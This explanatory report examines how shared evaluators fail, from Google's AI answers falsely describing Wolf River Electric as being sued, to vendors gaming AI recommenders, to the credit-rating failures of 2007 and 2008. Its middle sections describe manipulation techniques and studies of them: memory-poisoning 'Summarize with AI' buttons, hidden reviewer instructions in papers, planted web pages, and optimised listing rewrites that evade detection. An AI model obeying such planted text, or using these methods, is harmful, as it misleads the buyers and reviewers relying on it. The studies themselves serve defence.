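Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024 its employees found a false statement about the company in the AI-generated answers that Google shows with its search results. According to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint against Google, the answer described the company as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. It also listed details such as hidden fees and high-pressure tactics.

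Google's answer cited four sources. The complaint says that two of them, a notice from the attorney general and a story by KROC News, never mention Wolf River. Both are about a real lawsuit against other solar companies. The other two, a newspaper article and a customer review, contain nothing about a suit against Wolf River. The system may have merged pages about the company with pages about the real lawsuit.

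Other searches returned different versions of the mistake. One version was that the attorney general had sued Wolf River in 2022 along with other solar companies. Another was that Wolf River, which does not lend money, was among the solar lenders the state had sued. So a customer who checked the first answer by rewording the question could have found what looked like confirmation.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. According to the company, former customers said they had backed out after seeing in Google searches that the company had settled a suit with the attorney general. The government had never sued it. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that executives tried and failed to correct the mistake with Google's own tools. Justin Nielsen, a co-founder, said that customers who see such a warning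 are nearly impossible to win back. This is the company's account of its losses, and some customers may have cancelled for other reasons.

Wolf River sued in a Minnesota court in March 2025, and the case then moved to federal court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed a deadline. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed the company or caused the cancellations.

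The dispute involves one company's evaluator, so it illustrates how far a single mistake can spread, but not how often different models make the same one. A customer who thought to ask a rival assistant might have got the right answer.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google after an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender and he lost a concert, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026). In July 2026 Google failed to get out of a similar suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common such mistakes are, because they come only from people who discovered the false statement and could afford a lawyer.

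### Why a wrong verdict may last

Complaining to the company that runs an evaluator doesn't always get a mistake corrected. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews included the claim that he was serving a life sentence. He alleges that the claim appeared again in June 2026, long after he had told Google it was wrong (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). In Germany, Google's answers falsely linked two publishers to fraudulent schemes. ASIS International (2026) reports that Google did not correct the answers even after the publishers sent a formal demand. A German court held Google liable, and Google said it would appeal (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling*, 2026).

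Most rejected suppliers have less evidence than these plaintiffs, who could point to a public record. A supplier that nobody buys from has no deliveries to prove it would have been on time. Suppose an evaluator judges 800 sound suppliers and 200 unsound ones, and is right about 90% of each group. It accepts 720 sound suppliers and 20 unsound ones, so buyers who follow its advice find that 97% of the suppliers it approved were sound, and the evaluator looks more accurate than it is. It also rejects 260 suppliers, of which 80 (31%) were sound, but no orders exist to prove it.

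The missing orders can also stop an evaluator from learning. Suppose a new supplier delivers on time 90% of the time and its established rival 78%. An evaluator chooses between them after the new firm's first five orders. There is an 8.1% chance that two or more of those are late, which would leave the new firm with an on-time record of 60% or worse. The evaluator then recommends the rival, and the new firm gets no more orders to repair its record. If four evaluators each see a different five orders, the chance that all four reject the new firm is about one in 23,000. A single evaluator that waited for all 20 orders would still reject it 4.3% of the time.

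This trap occurs in Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of 1,000 people choosing between two options. They also prove that a shared record makes the trap more likely over a long enough period, and consider it perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their hiring simulations, where firms can't all choose the same candidate, polyculture still did better than an ordinary shared evaluator. But a shared evaluator that began with all the firms' information produced better hires than either.

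They also give reasons why the problem may be smaller in practice. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show people some options that their systems rate lower, to learn more about those options. Buyers who have unusual needs or ignore the advice also provide information that helps everyone else. Vetting leaves less room for such experiments, because a doubtful supplier could cost the brewer her deposit.

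Under polyculture, some buyer will often have dealt with a firm that others rejected and can vouch for it. Under monoculture, only buyers who ignore the evaluator can vouch for the firm, and they may prefer to keep a good supplier to themselves. Toups and colleagues point out that companies often can't see one another's decisions, so none of them may know that they have all rejected the same person. No single company is responsible for the combined result. An outside researcher would have to link one person's results across many companies, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that this may be impossible for privacy reasons. A right to dispute a verdict would help only those who know about the verdict.

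Better models may not fix the mistakes that all of them share. Toups and colleagues studied how one of the three commercial systems' errors changed when it improved from one year to the next. Both other systems had also got 27% of its initial errors wrong, but only 10% of the errors it went on to correct. The systems may have shared a blind spot, or these may have been hard cases that any system would learn last. The data end in 2022, so they don't show whether newer models follow the same pattern.

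A published verdict can also become evidence for later ones. According to Wolf River's complaint, Google's search box suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. Google says such suggestions reflect real searches, so each customer who followed this one could have seen the false statement and made the suggestion more popular. This loop is plausible but unproven. If one of those customers then wrote on a forum that the state was suing the company, an assistant searching the web could cite the post with no sign of where the claim began. Wolf River's attempt to clear its name may make the confusion worse, because accurate news stories about the company now contain the word "lawsuit" too.

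## Why and how do vendors game a shared evaluator?

Google's false statement about Wolf River Electric was probably an accident. Vendors can also mislead an evaluator on purpose, and they can earn more by doing so when more buyers rely on it.

Suppose a dishonest vendor must spend $20,000 to find a way to fool an evaluator, and then earns $5 from each buyer who follows the bad advice. If 10,000 buyers use the same evaluator, the attack earns $50,000, for a profit of $30,000. If the buyers divide evenly among ten evaluators that are equally hard to fool, an attack on one of them reaches 1,000 buyers and earns $5,000, so the vendor loses $15,000.

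At these prices, an evaluator is worth attacking once more than 40% of the buyers use it. Going by Comscore's June estimates of US prompts, a vendor would profit from attacking ChatGPT alone but not Gemini alone.

The protection disappears if one trick works on every evaluator. The vendor then pays $20,000 once and earns $50,000, just as under monoculture. The vendor breaks even if a trick designed for one evaluator also fools only a third of the buyers using each of the other nine.

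Cheap attacks also remove the protection. If fooling each evaluator costs $100, the vendor can attack all ten and still make $49,000.

A shared evaluator may also be able to afford a better defence. Suppose each buyer contributes $2 towards security, and every dollar an evaluator spends on it adds $2 to the cost of an attack. The shared evaluator has $20,000 to spend, which raises the cost of fooling it to $60,000, more than the vendor could earn. Each of the ten smaller evaluators has $2,000, which raises the cost to only $24,000, so a trick that works on all ten for that amount would still be profitable.

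### When gaming pays better than improving

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Firms with detailed websites may tend to be better suppliers, because a careful firm takes care over both its website and its work. But once buyers' assistants reward detailed websites, careless firms will pay for them too, and buyers will learn much less from the detail.

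Some efforts to score well do make a firm better. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when an evaluator can encourage that kind of effort. In their model, a person or firm divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only some features that the effort affects, such as test scores, and combines them into a verdict.

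Suppose an evaluator gives a maker of fittings two scores, one for its coverage on other websites and one for its test documents. The firm has 100 hours to spend. Each hour spent improving its fittings adds 0.6 points to both scores. Each hour spent planting flattering articles adds 1 point to the first score only, and each hour spent doctoring documents adds 1 point to the second only.

If the evaluator counts only the articles, planting them earns 100 points and better fittings earn 60, so the firm will game the evaluator. If it averages the two scores, better fittings still earn 60, but gaming earns 50, however the firm divides its time. Any weighting from 40:60 to 60:40 makes honest work at least as rewarding as gaming.

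Now suppose an hour of honest work adds only 0.4 points to each score. The firm can get 40 on both scores by making better fittings, or 50 on both by splitting its time between the two kinds of gaming. Since gaming now produces higher scores on both, any rule that rewards higher scores will reward gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in their model, if the firm can't raise its scores by moving effort from honest work to gaming in this way, some weighted sum of the scores will make honest work its best choice.

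They also consider two defences that seem easier. Keeping the rule secret tends to fail because people can work it out from the evaluator's decisions, and insiders have an advantage until they do. Using a rule whose results don't depend on anyone's behaviour would stop gaming but give firms no reason to improve.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that many evaluators aren't necessarily harder to game than one, because a firm doesn't have to impress all of them. Suppose one evaluator uses only the articles and another only the documents, and each passes firms that score at least 80. In the first version of the example, honest work earns 60 from each and passes neither, while planting articles passes one. With a pass mark of 55, honest work passes both and becomes the better choice. A single evaluator that averaged the two scores would give the honest firm 60 and the gamer 50, so the gamer would never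 pass when the honest firm failed, whatever the pass mark.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that gaming gives no compelling reason to prefer polyculture. In their best case, the shared evaluator combines several different measures, so a trick that raises one score doesn't affect the others. But averaging the scores won't help if the same planted article raises all of them.

### What vendors have tried

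In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in the memories of people's AI assistants. Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Some websites had a button marked "Summarize with AI". Clicking it told the reader's assistant to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts in links sent by email during a 60-day period. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. The companies were real businesses, one of them a security vendor, and free software made the buttons easy to add.

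Microsoft did not report how many of these attempts changed a recommendation, and their effects varied between assistants and over time. Companies aimed the prompts at several brands of assistant, so choosing a less popular one offers little protection. Asking a second assistant might help more, because a note planted in one assistant's memory doesn't appear in another's.

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested a simpler method by spending 20 minutes writing a page on a personal website. The page ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain first, based on a contest that never took place. Germain told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes the BBC article's remark that Claude "wasn't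 fooled". This was a single test, and it doesn't show whether Claude distrusted the page or never found it.

The trick worked partly because its subject was obscure, according to CleanTechnica (2026). Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that hardly anyone had searched for it, so there was little competition. A small maker of fittings with four reviews is similarly obscure, so few true pages would contradict a false one about it. At 20 minutes a page, a vendor could write one for every assistant on the market.

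Publishing first may also help. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published a rival page that claimed the title, but the assistant still named Germain. Germain told Pierre-Louis this was because other pages had repeated the original claim by then. They included the BBC article that exposed the claim as false, so if he is right, the assistant treated a correction as further support.

Scientists have tried to influence AI reviewers in much the same way. *Nikkei Asia* reported in July 2025 that 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden instructions, such as a request for a positive review only. The instructions were in white or tiny text that a person would miss but a model would read. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who leave their work to AI. The report did not establish whether the instructions improved any paper's review.

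Governments and their supporters may have the money to do this on a much larger scale. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported on a pro-Russian network of about 150 websites, known as Pravda, which had few human readers and published millions of articles a year. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found such claims in only 5% of answers from four chatbots, mostly on subjects that better sources had not covered. NewsGuard's leading questions may explain part of the difference. Both results suggest that an evaluator is easiest to mislead when few other sources are available.

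### How the providers responded

Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. Microsoft says its Copilot assistant filters out known forms of attack, separates a user's instructions from text found elsewhere and lets users see and delete what it remembers. In several cases, Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

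Google extended its spam rules from its list of links to its AI answers in May 2026, according to *Google AI Spam Policy* (Corbeels, 2026). *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites research from Cornell Tech and reports that the rules are difficult to enforce. Google's John Mueller has advised companies against quick tricks such as "best of" lists, saying that Google's systems will eventually catch them, according to *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026).

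Some evidence suggests that they have begun to. Many companies publish a list of the best products in their field and put their own first. Lily Ray, the search consultant who gave Germain the idea for the hot dog test, found that citations of such pages in Google's AI Overviews had fallen by 38%. Ray also checked 100 searches for business software. When Google's AI answers cited a company's own list, they left that company out of their recommendations 83% of the time (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). A company that publishes such a list may therefore be advertising its competitors. But the 83% figure doesn't show how often Google would have recommended the company without the list, and search consultants sell advice to companies that Google has penalised.

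A fix by Google protects everyone who uses Google's answers, but it does nothing for people who use ChatGPT unless OpenAI makes a similar change.

### Do clearer descriptions work on every model?

*Generative engine optimization* means editing web pages or product text so that AI models cite or recommend them more often. It can be honest or dishonest. A firm that adds a missing pressure rating to its product page helps the evaluator, and if the firm then ranks higher, the ranking may be more accurate. Calling its fittings "world-class" is persuasion, because it gives the buyer nothing to check. Inventing a rating or hiding an instruction to the model in the page is deception.

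In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) mainly tested honest rewriting of product listings. They collected 13,746 requests for product advice, based on Reddit posts, and matched each with ten Amazon listings. In 2,000 cases, they told a model to rewrite one listing and keep to the facts. Five other models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) ranked the ten listings before and after the rewrite.

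Asking a model in one sentence to rewrite a listing so that it ranks higher had modest effects. GPT-5's rewrites raised the product on all five models, by an average of 0.13 to 0.87 places. Claude's rewrites raised it 1.12 places on Llama but lowered it 0.20 places on GPT-5. GPT-4o mini's rewrites lowered the average rank on every model, so a seller can easily hurt its own ranking this way.

Bagga and colleagues also tried fifteen sets of instructions for rewriting the listing in popular styles. Rewriting it as an advertisement lowered its rank by nearly two places on average. They then had a program repeatedly revise the instructions, guided by the rankings of four models. The sets came to resemble one another, all calling for factual, well-organised text in the words a buyer might use. Most worked better than the original versions on GPT-5 and Claude, which had played no part in the revisions.

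Much of that improvement came from undoing the harm of bad instructions. Compared with the original listings, the best revised instructions raised a product by only 0.11 places on GPT-5 and 0.40 on Claude. Clear writing seems to help a little on most models, so using several models wouldn't remove its advantage, but there is little reason to remove it. The experiment did not test whether buyers ended up with better products, or what happens when every seller rewrites at once.

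### Does praise?

AI agents often choose software tools from a registry, a public directory in which each provider describes its own tool. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a task and a choice of two tools. The tools' descriptions were equivalent, except that one added uncheckable praise, such as calling a weather tool "world-class". With four kinds of praise together, the share of trials in which the model chose the praised tool rose by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Replacing the praise with a checkable specification worked about as well as one superlative.

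In an earlier, less controlled test, all five models preferred sales copy to a plain description of the same tool. DeepSeek-V3 chose the sales copy in 95% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68%. When Wang tested each kind of praise separately, none had much effect on Claude, while superlatives strongly affected the other three models tested.

Praise could also lead the models to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. They never chose one that covered the wrong region or language, even with praise. But when the tool's limit was a number, such as a maximum file size, praise raised nano's share of wrong choices from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. Praise might similarly lead an assistant to choose a fitting with too low a pressure rating, though Wang tested only software tools.

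Labelling the sales copy "Sponsored" reduced its share by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models but hardly affected DeepSeek. A general warning that some providers were commercial partners affected only Claude. Showing the limits in separate data fields, with no sales text, raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%.

Honest providers also have a reason to add praise. In Wang's model of the incentives, a provider gains by praising its tool whatever its rivals do. If they all do this, each returns to an equal share of the traffic, and the praise gives the agents no information.

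These results are hard to reconcile with the failure of the advertising style in E-GEO, but the tests differed. Wang added praise to one of two otherwise equivalent descriptions, so the models had little other basis for choosing between them. For E-GEO, Bagga and colleagues rewrote whole listings, which may have obscured details that the buyer had asked for, and they instructed the ranking models to look out for misleading text.

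In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how large a price increase a persuasive sentence could offset. They showed a model two closely matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If a $100 product reached that point at $115, the sentence was worth 15% of the original price. The table shows the results for headphones.

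| Model | "Recommended by audio experts" | "#1 best-selling", over 100,000 customers | "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.4% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.6% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.0% | 8.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 15.1% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 1.5% | 15.4% | 0.0% |

Jev is a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The best-seller claim worked on all six models. The values in the last column, which compares two ways of stating the same fact, ranged from zero to 22.3%. A claim of scarcity ("Only a few left in stock") was worth 2% at most on any model. When prices were equal, GPT-4o chose the scarce product 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet only 19%, so a seller who used this line to do better with GPT-4o would do worse with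 Claude Sonnet.

The differences in the table partly reflect how much weight each model gives to price. Claude Sonnet almost always chooses the cheaper of two identical products, so a persuasive sentence can offset only a small price difference. When the prices were equal, every language model in the table chose the expert-endorsed product at least 75% of the time. Asking a second model may therefore expose an overpriced product with a good slogan, but it often won't help when the dishonest seller matches the honest one's price.

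Buecheler and colleagues gave the models no information they could use to check the endorsement. They treated each sentence as true, but a dishonest seller could write the same words for free.

### Does deception?

Crude deception sometimes backfires. Bagga and colleagues told ranking models to mark down manipulative text and tested them with fourteen kinds of manipulation, including fake awards, invented reviews and direct orders to rank the product first. GPT-5 and Claude flagged most of these attempts, and the products usually lost rank. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama caught fewer, so a buyer using one of them would have benefited from also checking with GPT-5 or Claude.

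They then had a program revise some of the manipulative instructions to gain rank without being noticed. Instructions that had begun with extravagant praise ended up asking for neutral, factual prose. Compared with the unedited listings, GPT-5 ranked the original versions about four places lower and the revised ones about half a place higher. Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this simple defence, better content wins rather than manipulation. But a seller who states a false pressure rating in a neutral tone could pass the same check.

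*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found more room for manipulation. It compared 15 ways of editing the descriptions of 729 items, in lists of seven to ten, using four mostly small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. It scored a rise from last place to first as 1 and no change as 0.

In the strongest method, one model wrote additions to a description, and the ranking model's responses guided the search for better ones. On Llama, this method scored 0.179, or about 1.6 places in a list of ten, and moved 24% of the items into first place. The search took no more than about 25 minutes of processor time per item, which costs far less than the $20,000 attack in the opening example.

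The text written for Llama also worked on the other models. It scored 0.160 on Qwen, 0.187 on Mistral and 0.096 on GPT-4o mini, keeping 54% to 104% of its original effect. If sales rose in proportion to rank, that would be well above the one-third needed for a $20,000 attack on ten evaluators to break even. Across all the methods, those that worked best on one of these four models generally worked best on the others, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. But the mousepad title based on GPT-4.1's purchases lost most of its effect on Claude and Gemini.

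Full access to Llama's internal workings helped surprisingly little. Attacks that used it scored at most 0.031, perhaps because the attackers had not seen the instructions Llama would be given for the ranking. Keeping those instructions secret may stop some attacks, but it won't stop attackers who can test their text on the working system, as any customer of a public assistant can.

Using a different kind of evaluator protected against gaming more than using a different brand of language model. Nimase and colleagues also used a cross-encoder, a smaller program that scores each description against the request separately. Adding quotations to a description raised the item on all four language models but lowered it on the cross-encoder. Other edits worked better on the cross-encoder than on the language models, so it was not a safer evaluator by itself. But an item that rises on one kind of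 evaluator and falls on the other is worth checking.

Detection helped, but it also flagged some honest sellers. Nimase and colleagues had another model look for text meant to influence a ranking, and set it to wrongly flag 6% of the original descriptions. It caught 60% of the strongest attack's additions when Llama had written them, but only 22% when Qwen had. A filter that used a list of promotional words caught different cases. Using both filters cut the average gain from Qwen's additions by more than half, from 0.177 to 0.081, but wrongly flagged 10% of the original descriptions. No attacker had tested its text against the detecting model, and one that did might keep more of the gain. If a shared evaluator used both filters and rejected every firm they flagged, one honest seller in ten could lose all its buyers at once.

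## What do the credit-rating failures of 2007 and 2008 show?

Investors have long relied on three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, to judge which borrowers will repay. The agencies grade bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. On the scale that S&P and Fitch use, grades run from AAA, or triple-A, down to D for a borrower that has defaulted. Investors call bonds rated BBB− or higher investment grade and the rest speculative. From mid-2007 the agencies had to lower thousands of triple-A grades they had given only a year or two earlier. Economists have studied this failure closely, partly because it is clear afterwards whether a bond paid or defaulted.

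### How the grades became compulsory

John Moody began selling ratings of American railway bonds to investors in 1909, and for about sixty years investors paid for the rating agencies' work. In the early 1970s the agencies instead began charging the companies and governments that issued the bonds. The usual explanation is that photocopiers let investors share a rating manual that only one of them had bought. Everyone could now read the ratings for free, but the agencies' income came from the issuers they rated.

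By then, regulators had also written the grades into law. In 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to recognise particular agencies whose grades counted under its rules. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) describes later international rules that required banks to hold only half as much capital against a triple-A security as against other investment-grade ones. This gave banks a reason to want the grade whether or not they believed it.

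The brewer can ignore an assistant's verdict, but a fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds can't buy an unrated one, even if its manager thinks the bond is sound. Issuers therefore needed the grade to sell to those funds.

The agencies had built their expertise on single companies, but in the 2000s much of their growth came from *structured finance*, which means pooling many loans and selling claims on the pool. By 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating such products and 32% from rating corporate bonds. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007. Roughly 60% of structured products were rated triple-A, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

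### Two bonds and a safe-looking claim

Two bonds are enough to show how banks make safe securities out of risky loans. Each bond promises to pay $1 but has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. A bank pools them and sells two claims on the pool. The junior claim takes the first $1 of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both default.

The senior claim's risk follows the same formula as the chance that two assistants are both wrong. If the defaults have correlation *r*, the chance that both bonds default is 0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.01 + 0.09*r*. If the defaults are independent, this is 1%, and the bank has turned half of a risky pool into a claim ten times safer than a single bond. With a correlation of 0.2, it is 2.8%. If the bonds always default together, it is 10%, and the senior claim is as risky as a single bond.

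Most of the losses come in slumps, which the average doesn't show. Suppose house prices slump in one period out of ten, and each bond defaults 50% of the time in a slump and 5.6% of the time otherwise. Each bond has a 10% chance of default overall, and the correlation between defaults is about 0.2. Of 1,000 senior claims on separate pairs of bonds, about three fail in an ordinary period and 250 in a slump. An agency that assumed defaults were independent would have expected ten failures in either kind of period.

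Banks then repeated the process with the leftover claims. A *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO, is a set of claims on a pool of bonds or loans, and by 2006 more than half of CDOs by value had other structured products in their pools. If defaults are independent, the junior claim in the two-bond example fails 19% of the time, and a senior claim on a pool of two such junior claims from different pairs fails only 3.6% of the time. If a slump can hit both pairs at once, that senior claim fails 6.7% of the time overall and 56% of the time during a slump.

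Coval and colleagues simulated the effect at a realistic scale. They built 40 pools of 100 bonds each, gave every bond a 5% chance of default over five years, and set the correlation within each pool at 0.2. They divided the claims on each pool into three layers, or *tranches*, and then made a second-generation CDO from the 40 middle tranches. The middle tranche of this new CDO earned a triple-A grade. When they raised the correlation within pools to 0.4, its grade fell to B+, well below investment grade. When they kept the correlation at 0.2 and raised each bond's chance of default to 7.5%, it fell to BBB−. An error of that size would barely have changed the grade of an ordinary bond.

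The agencies had little data for estimating either number, because large-scale lending to *subprime* borrowers, those with weak credit records, was new. Fitch's model relied on house prices rising by a few percent a year, as they had for fifty years. In March 2007 an investment firm, First Pacific Advisors, asked Fitch what would happen if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period. Fitch replied that the models "would break down completely".

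### Were the raters correlated too?

The correlation in the two-bond example is between the bonds being rated, and it would matter just as much if there were only one agency. Separately, the agencies may have made the same mistakes, for example because they shared an assumption about house prices. If so, a second agency's grade added little to the first.

When mortgages default together, many securities fail in the same slump, and if the agencies also err together, an investor who insists on two triple-A grades for everything still holds those securities. In the example with 1,000 senior claims, that investor loses a quarter of them, along with everyone else.

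Coval and colleagues note that the rating software of all three agencies used versions of one statistical technique for modelling joint defaults. But the agencies used different inputs. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, obtained the inputs that Moody's and S&P had each used for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the two agencies' default probabilities differed by 30.3% on average and their default correlations by 57.2%. In a common model, those differences changed the size of the triple-A tranche by 10.5%.

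Investors saw almost none of this disagreement in the analysts' private assessments, because the published grades were nearly uniform. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one graded triple-A, 96.3% by value were graded triple-A by both.

### What happened to the triple-A securities

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, by the staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry. The commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, gave figures for 2006 at a 2010 hearing, which HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* reproduces. That year Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to 9,029 mortgage securities worth $869 billion, more than 30 securities every working day. Of these, 83% later lost the grade. Only four American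 corporations held a triple-A from Moody's at the time of the hearing.

CDOs also lost most of their triple-A ratings. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, followed 916 CDOs and found that only 36.9% of the original triple-A ratings were intact by the end of July 2009. Of the triple-A tranches backed mostly by mortgage securities, 78.6% had been downgraded, compared with 30% of those backed by company loans.

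Some of these securities kept paying after they were downgraded from the top grade, so the 83% measures how wrong the grades were, not how much money was lost. Losses on lower-graded securities could be nearly total. An index of BBB-rated securities made from early-2007 subprime mortgages was trading at about five cents on the dollar by August 2008.

### Grades above the model's own answer

A shared faulty model only partly explains the failures, because the agencies often gave better grades than their models supported. Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's data and compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model would allow to be rated triple-A with the share that received that rating. The actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and the difference averaged 12.1 percentage points.

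An adjustment can be legitimate if, for example, the rating committee knows that a deal has insurance or an unusually good manager. The agencies had always said that a committee decided each grade and that the model was just one input. Griffin and Tang found that neither insurance nor the manager's experience explained the adjustments. The best predictor was a low triple-A share from the model. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the least triple-A, it allowed 42.6% and the agency added 26.8 percentage points. In the fifth where it allowed the most, the agency added practically nothing. The adjustments reduced the gap between these two groups from about 43 points to 16.

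The deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, which suggests the committees were not adding good information. The agency also failed to apply its own standard for triple-A. In the version Griffin and Tang published in 2012, 91.2% of the triple-A CDOs issued before April 2007 met only the default limit for AA, the next grade down. When both practices are taken into account, the average triple-A tranche had the protection the agency's rules required for BBB.

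### How lenders adapted to the score

An agency's model can also fail because people change their behavior once the score matters. Before lenders began selling most of their mortgages, loan officers asked about things that no form recorded. The University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* gives job security and upcoming expenses as examples. Investors who bought mortgages in bulk saw only recorded facts, chiefly the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value.

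In a hypothetical group of a hundred loan applicants who look identical on paper, twenty have insecure jobs and a 30% chance of default, and the other eighty have a 5% chance. A loan officer who asks about jobs lends only to the eighty, so 5% of the loans default, and a model fitted to those loans predicts a 5% default rate for borrowers with the same credit score. A lender that plans to sell the loans has less reason to ask, so it lends to all hundred, and 10% default. The model still predicts 5%, so its prediction is wrong even though nobody has forged anything.

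Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, looked for this effect in subprime mortgages that lenders issued and sold between 1997 and 2006. They found that as sales grew, lenders increasingly based interest rates on the facts they reported to investors. They also fitted a default model to loans from the years when lenders sold fewer of them and used it to predict defaults in later years. The model predicted too few defaults, and its errors were systematic. In an earlier abstract, Rajan and colleagues report that the error was concentrated among borrowers with low credit scores, little documentation and large loans relative to the value of the house, for whom a conversation with a loan officer would have revealed most.

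House prices and lending standards changed in the same years, so this can't be the whole reason for the defaults. But a general slump alone would not explain why the errors appear where the theory predicts. Pooling also magnified the errors. In the two-bond example with independent defaults, if each bond's risk is 10% but the agency puts it at 5%, the senior claim's risk is 1% but the agency puts it at 0.25%. The agency underestimates the bonds' risk by a factor of two and the senior claim's by a factor of four.

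### Shopping for a grade

An issuer that can choose its raters can get an inflated rating even if they are all honest. Suppose 70% of a deal deserves triple-A, and each agency's estimate of that share is right on average but varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the issuer uses the higher of two agencies' estimates, it gets 72.8% on average, and if it uses the highest of three, it gets 74.2%. The gain comes entirely from disagreement, so the issuer would gain nothing by shopping around if the agencies always gave the same estimate. In this case independent errors make the problem worse, as they do when a dishonest vendor can approach fifty buyers.

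In Skreta and Veldkamp's 2009 formal model of this behaviour, agencies keep to their standards and the issuers' choices alone inflate the published grades. In a rival model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, agencies themselves inflate grades to win business, and competition makes this easier. Griffin and colleagues, who summarise both models, call the second behaviour catering.

Investment banks had free copies of the agencies' rating software, so they could test a deal before submitting it, much as a vendor can test a web page on a public assistant. A bank that disliked a preliminary grade could pay a small fee to end the contract and keep the grade secret. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run a CDO rating team at Moody's, told the inquiry that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got two triple-A grades.

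Griffin and colleagues reasoned that the two explanations predict different results for securities with two ratings. If agencies are honest and issuers shop, a security rated triple-A by both Moody's and S&P has passed two real tests and should do better than one rated triple-A by only one agency. Investors evidently expected this, because they accepted lower yields on securities with both triple-A ratings. But among 2,790 CDOs, those with both did worse.

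The agencies' inputs suggest that the stricter agency raised its result towards its competitor's. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more triple-A than S&P's, S&P adjusted its own result upwards by about 7%. When S&P's assumptions were more generous, Moody's adjusted upwards by about 3.5%. The agencies did not confer directly, but a banker could tell one what the other was offering. Larger adjustments predicted more downgrades, and the agency that had first judged a pool riskier later downgraded it further. This suggests that the stricter agency had not raised its result because it had learned something good about the deal. Its original calculations contained a warning that never reached investors.

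These are statistical associations, and Griffin and colleagues present their regressions as approximations of how the agencies dealt with each other. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) offers contrary evidence. It found that among CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, tranches with only one rating, especially one from S&P, were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. That fits better with issuers shopping among honest raters than with agencies catering to issuers. However, its data end before many of the downgrades and cover a narrower group of CDOs. Shopping and catering could also have occurred together, since an agency has a reason to cater only if issuers can shop.

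### Does adding a competitor help?

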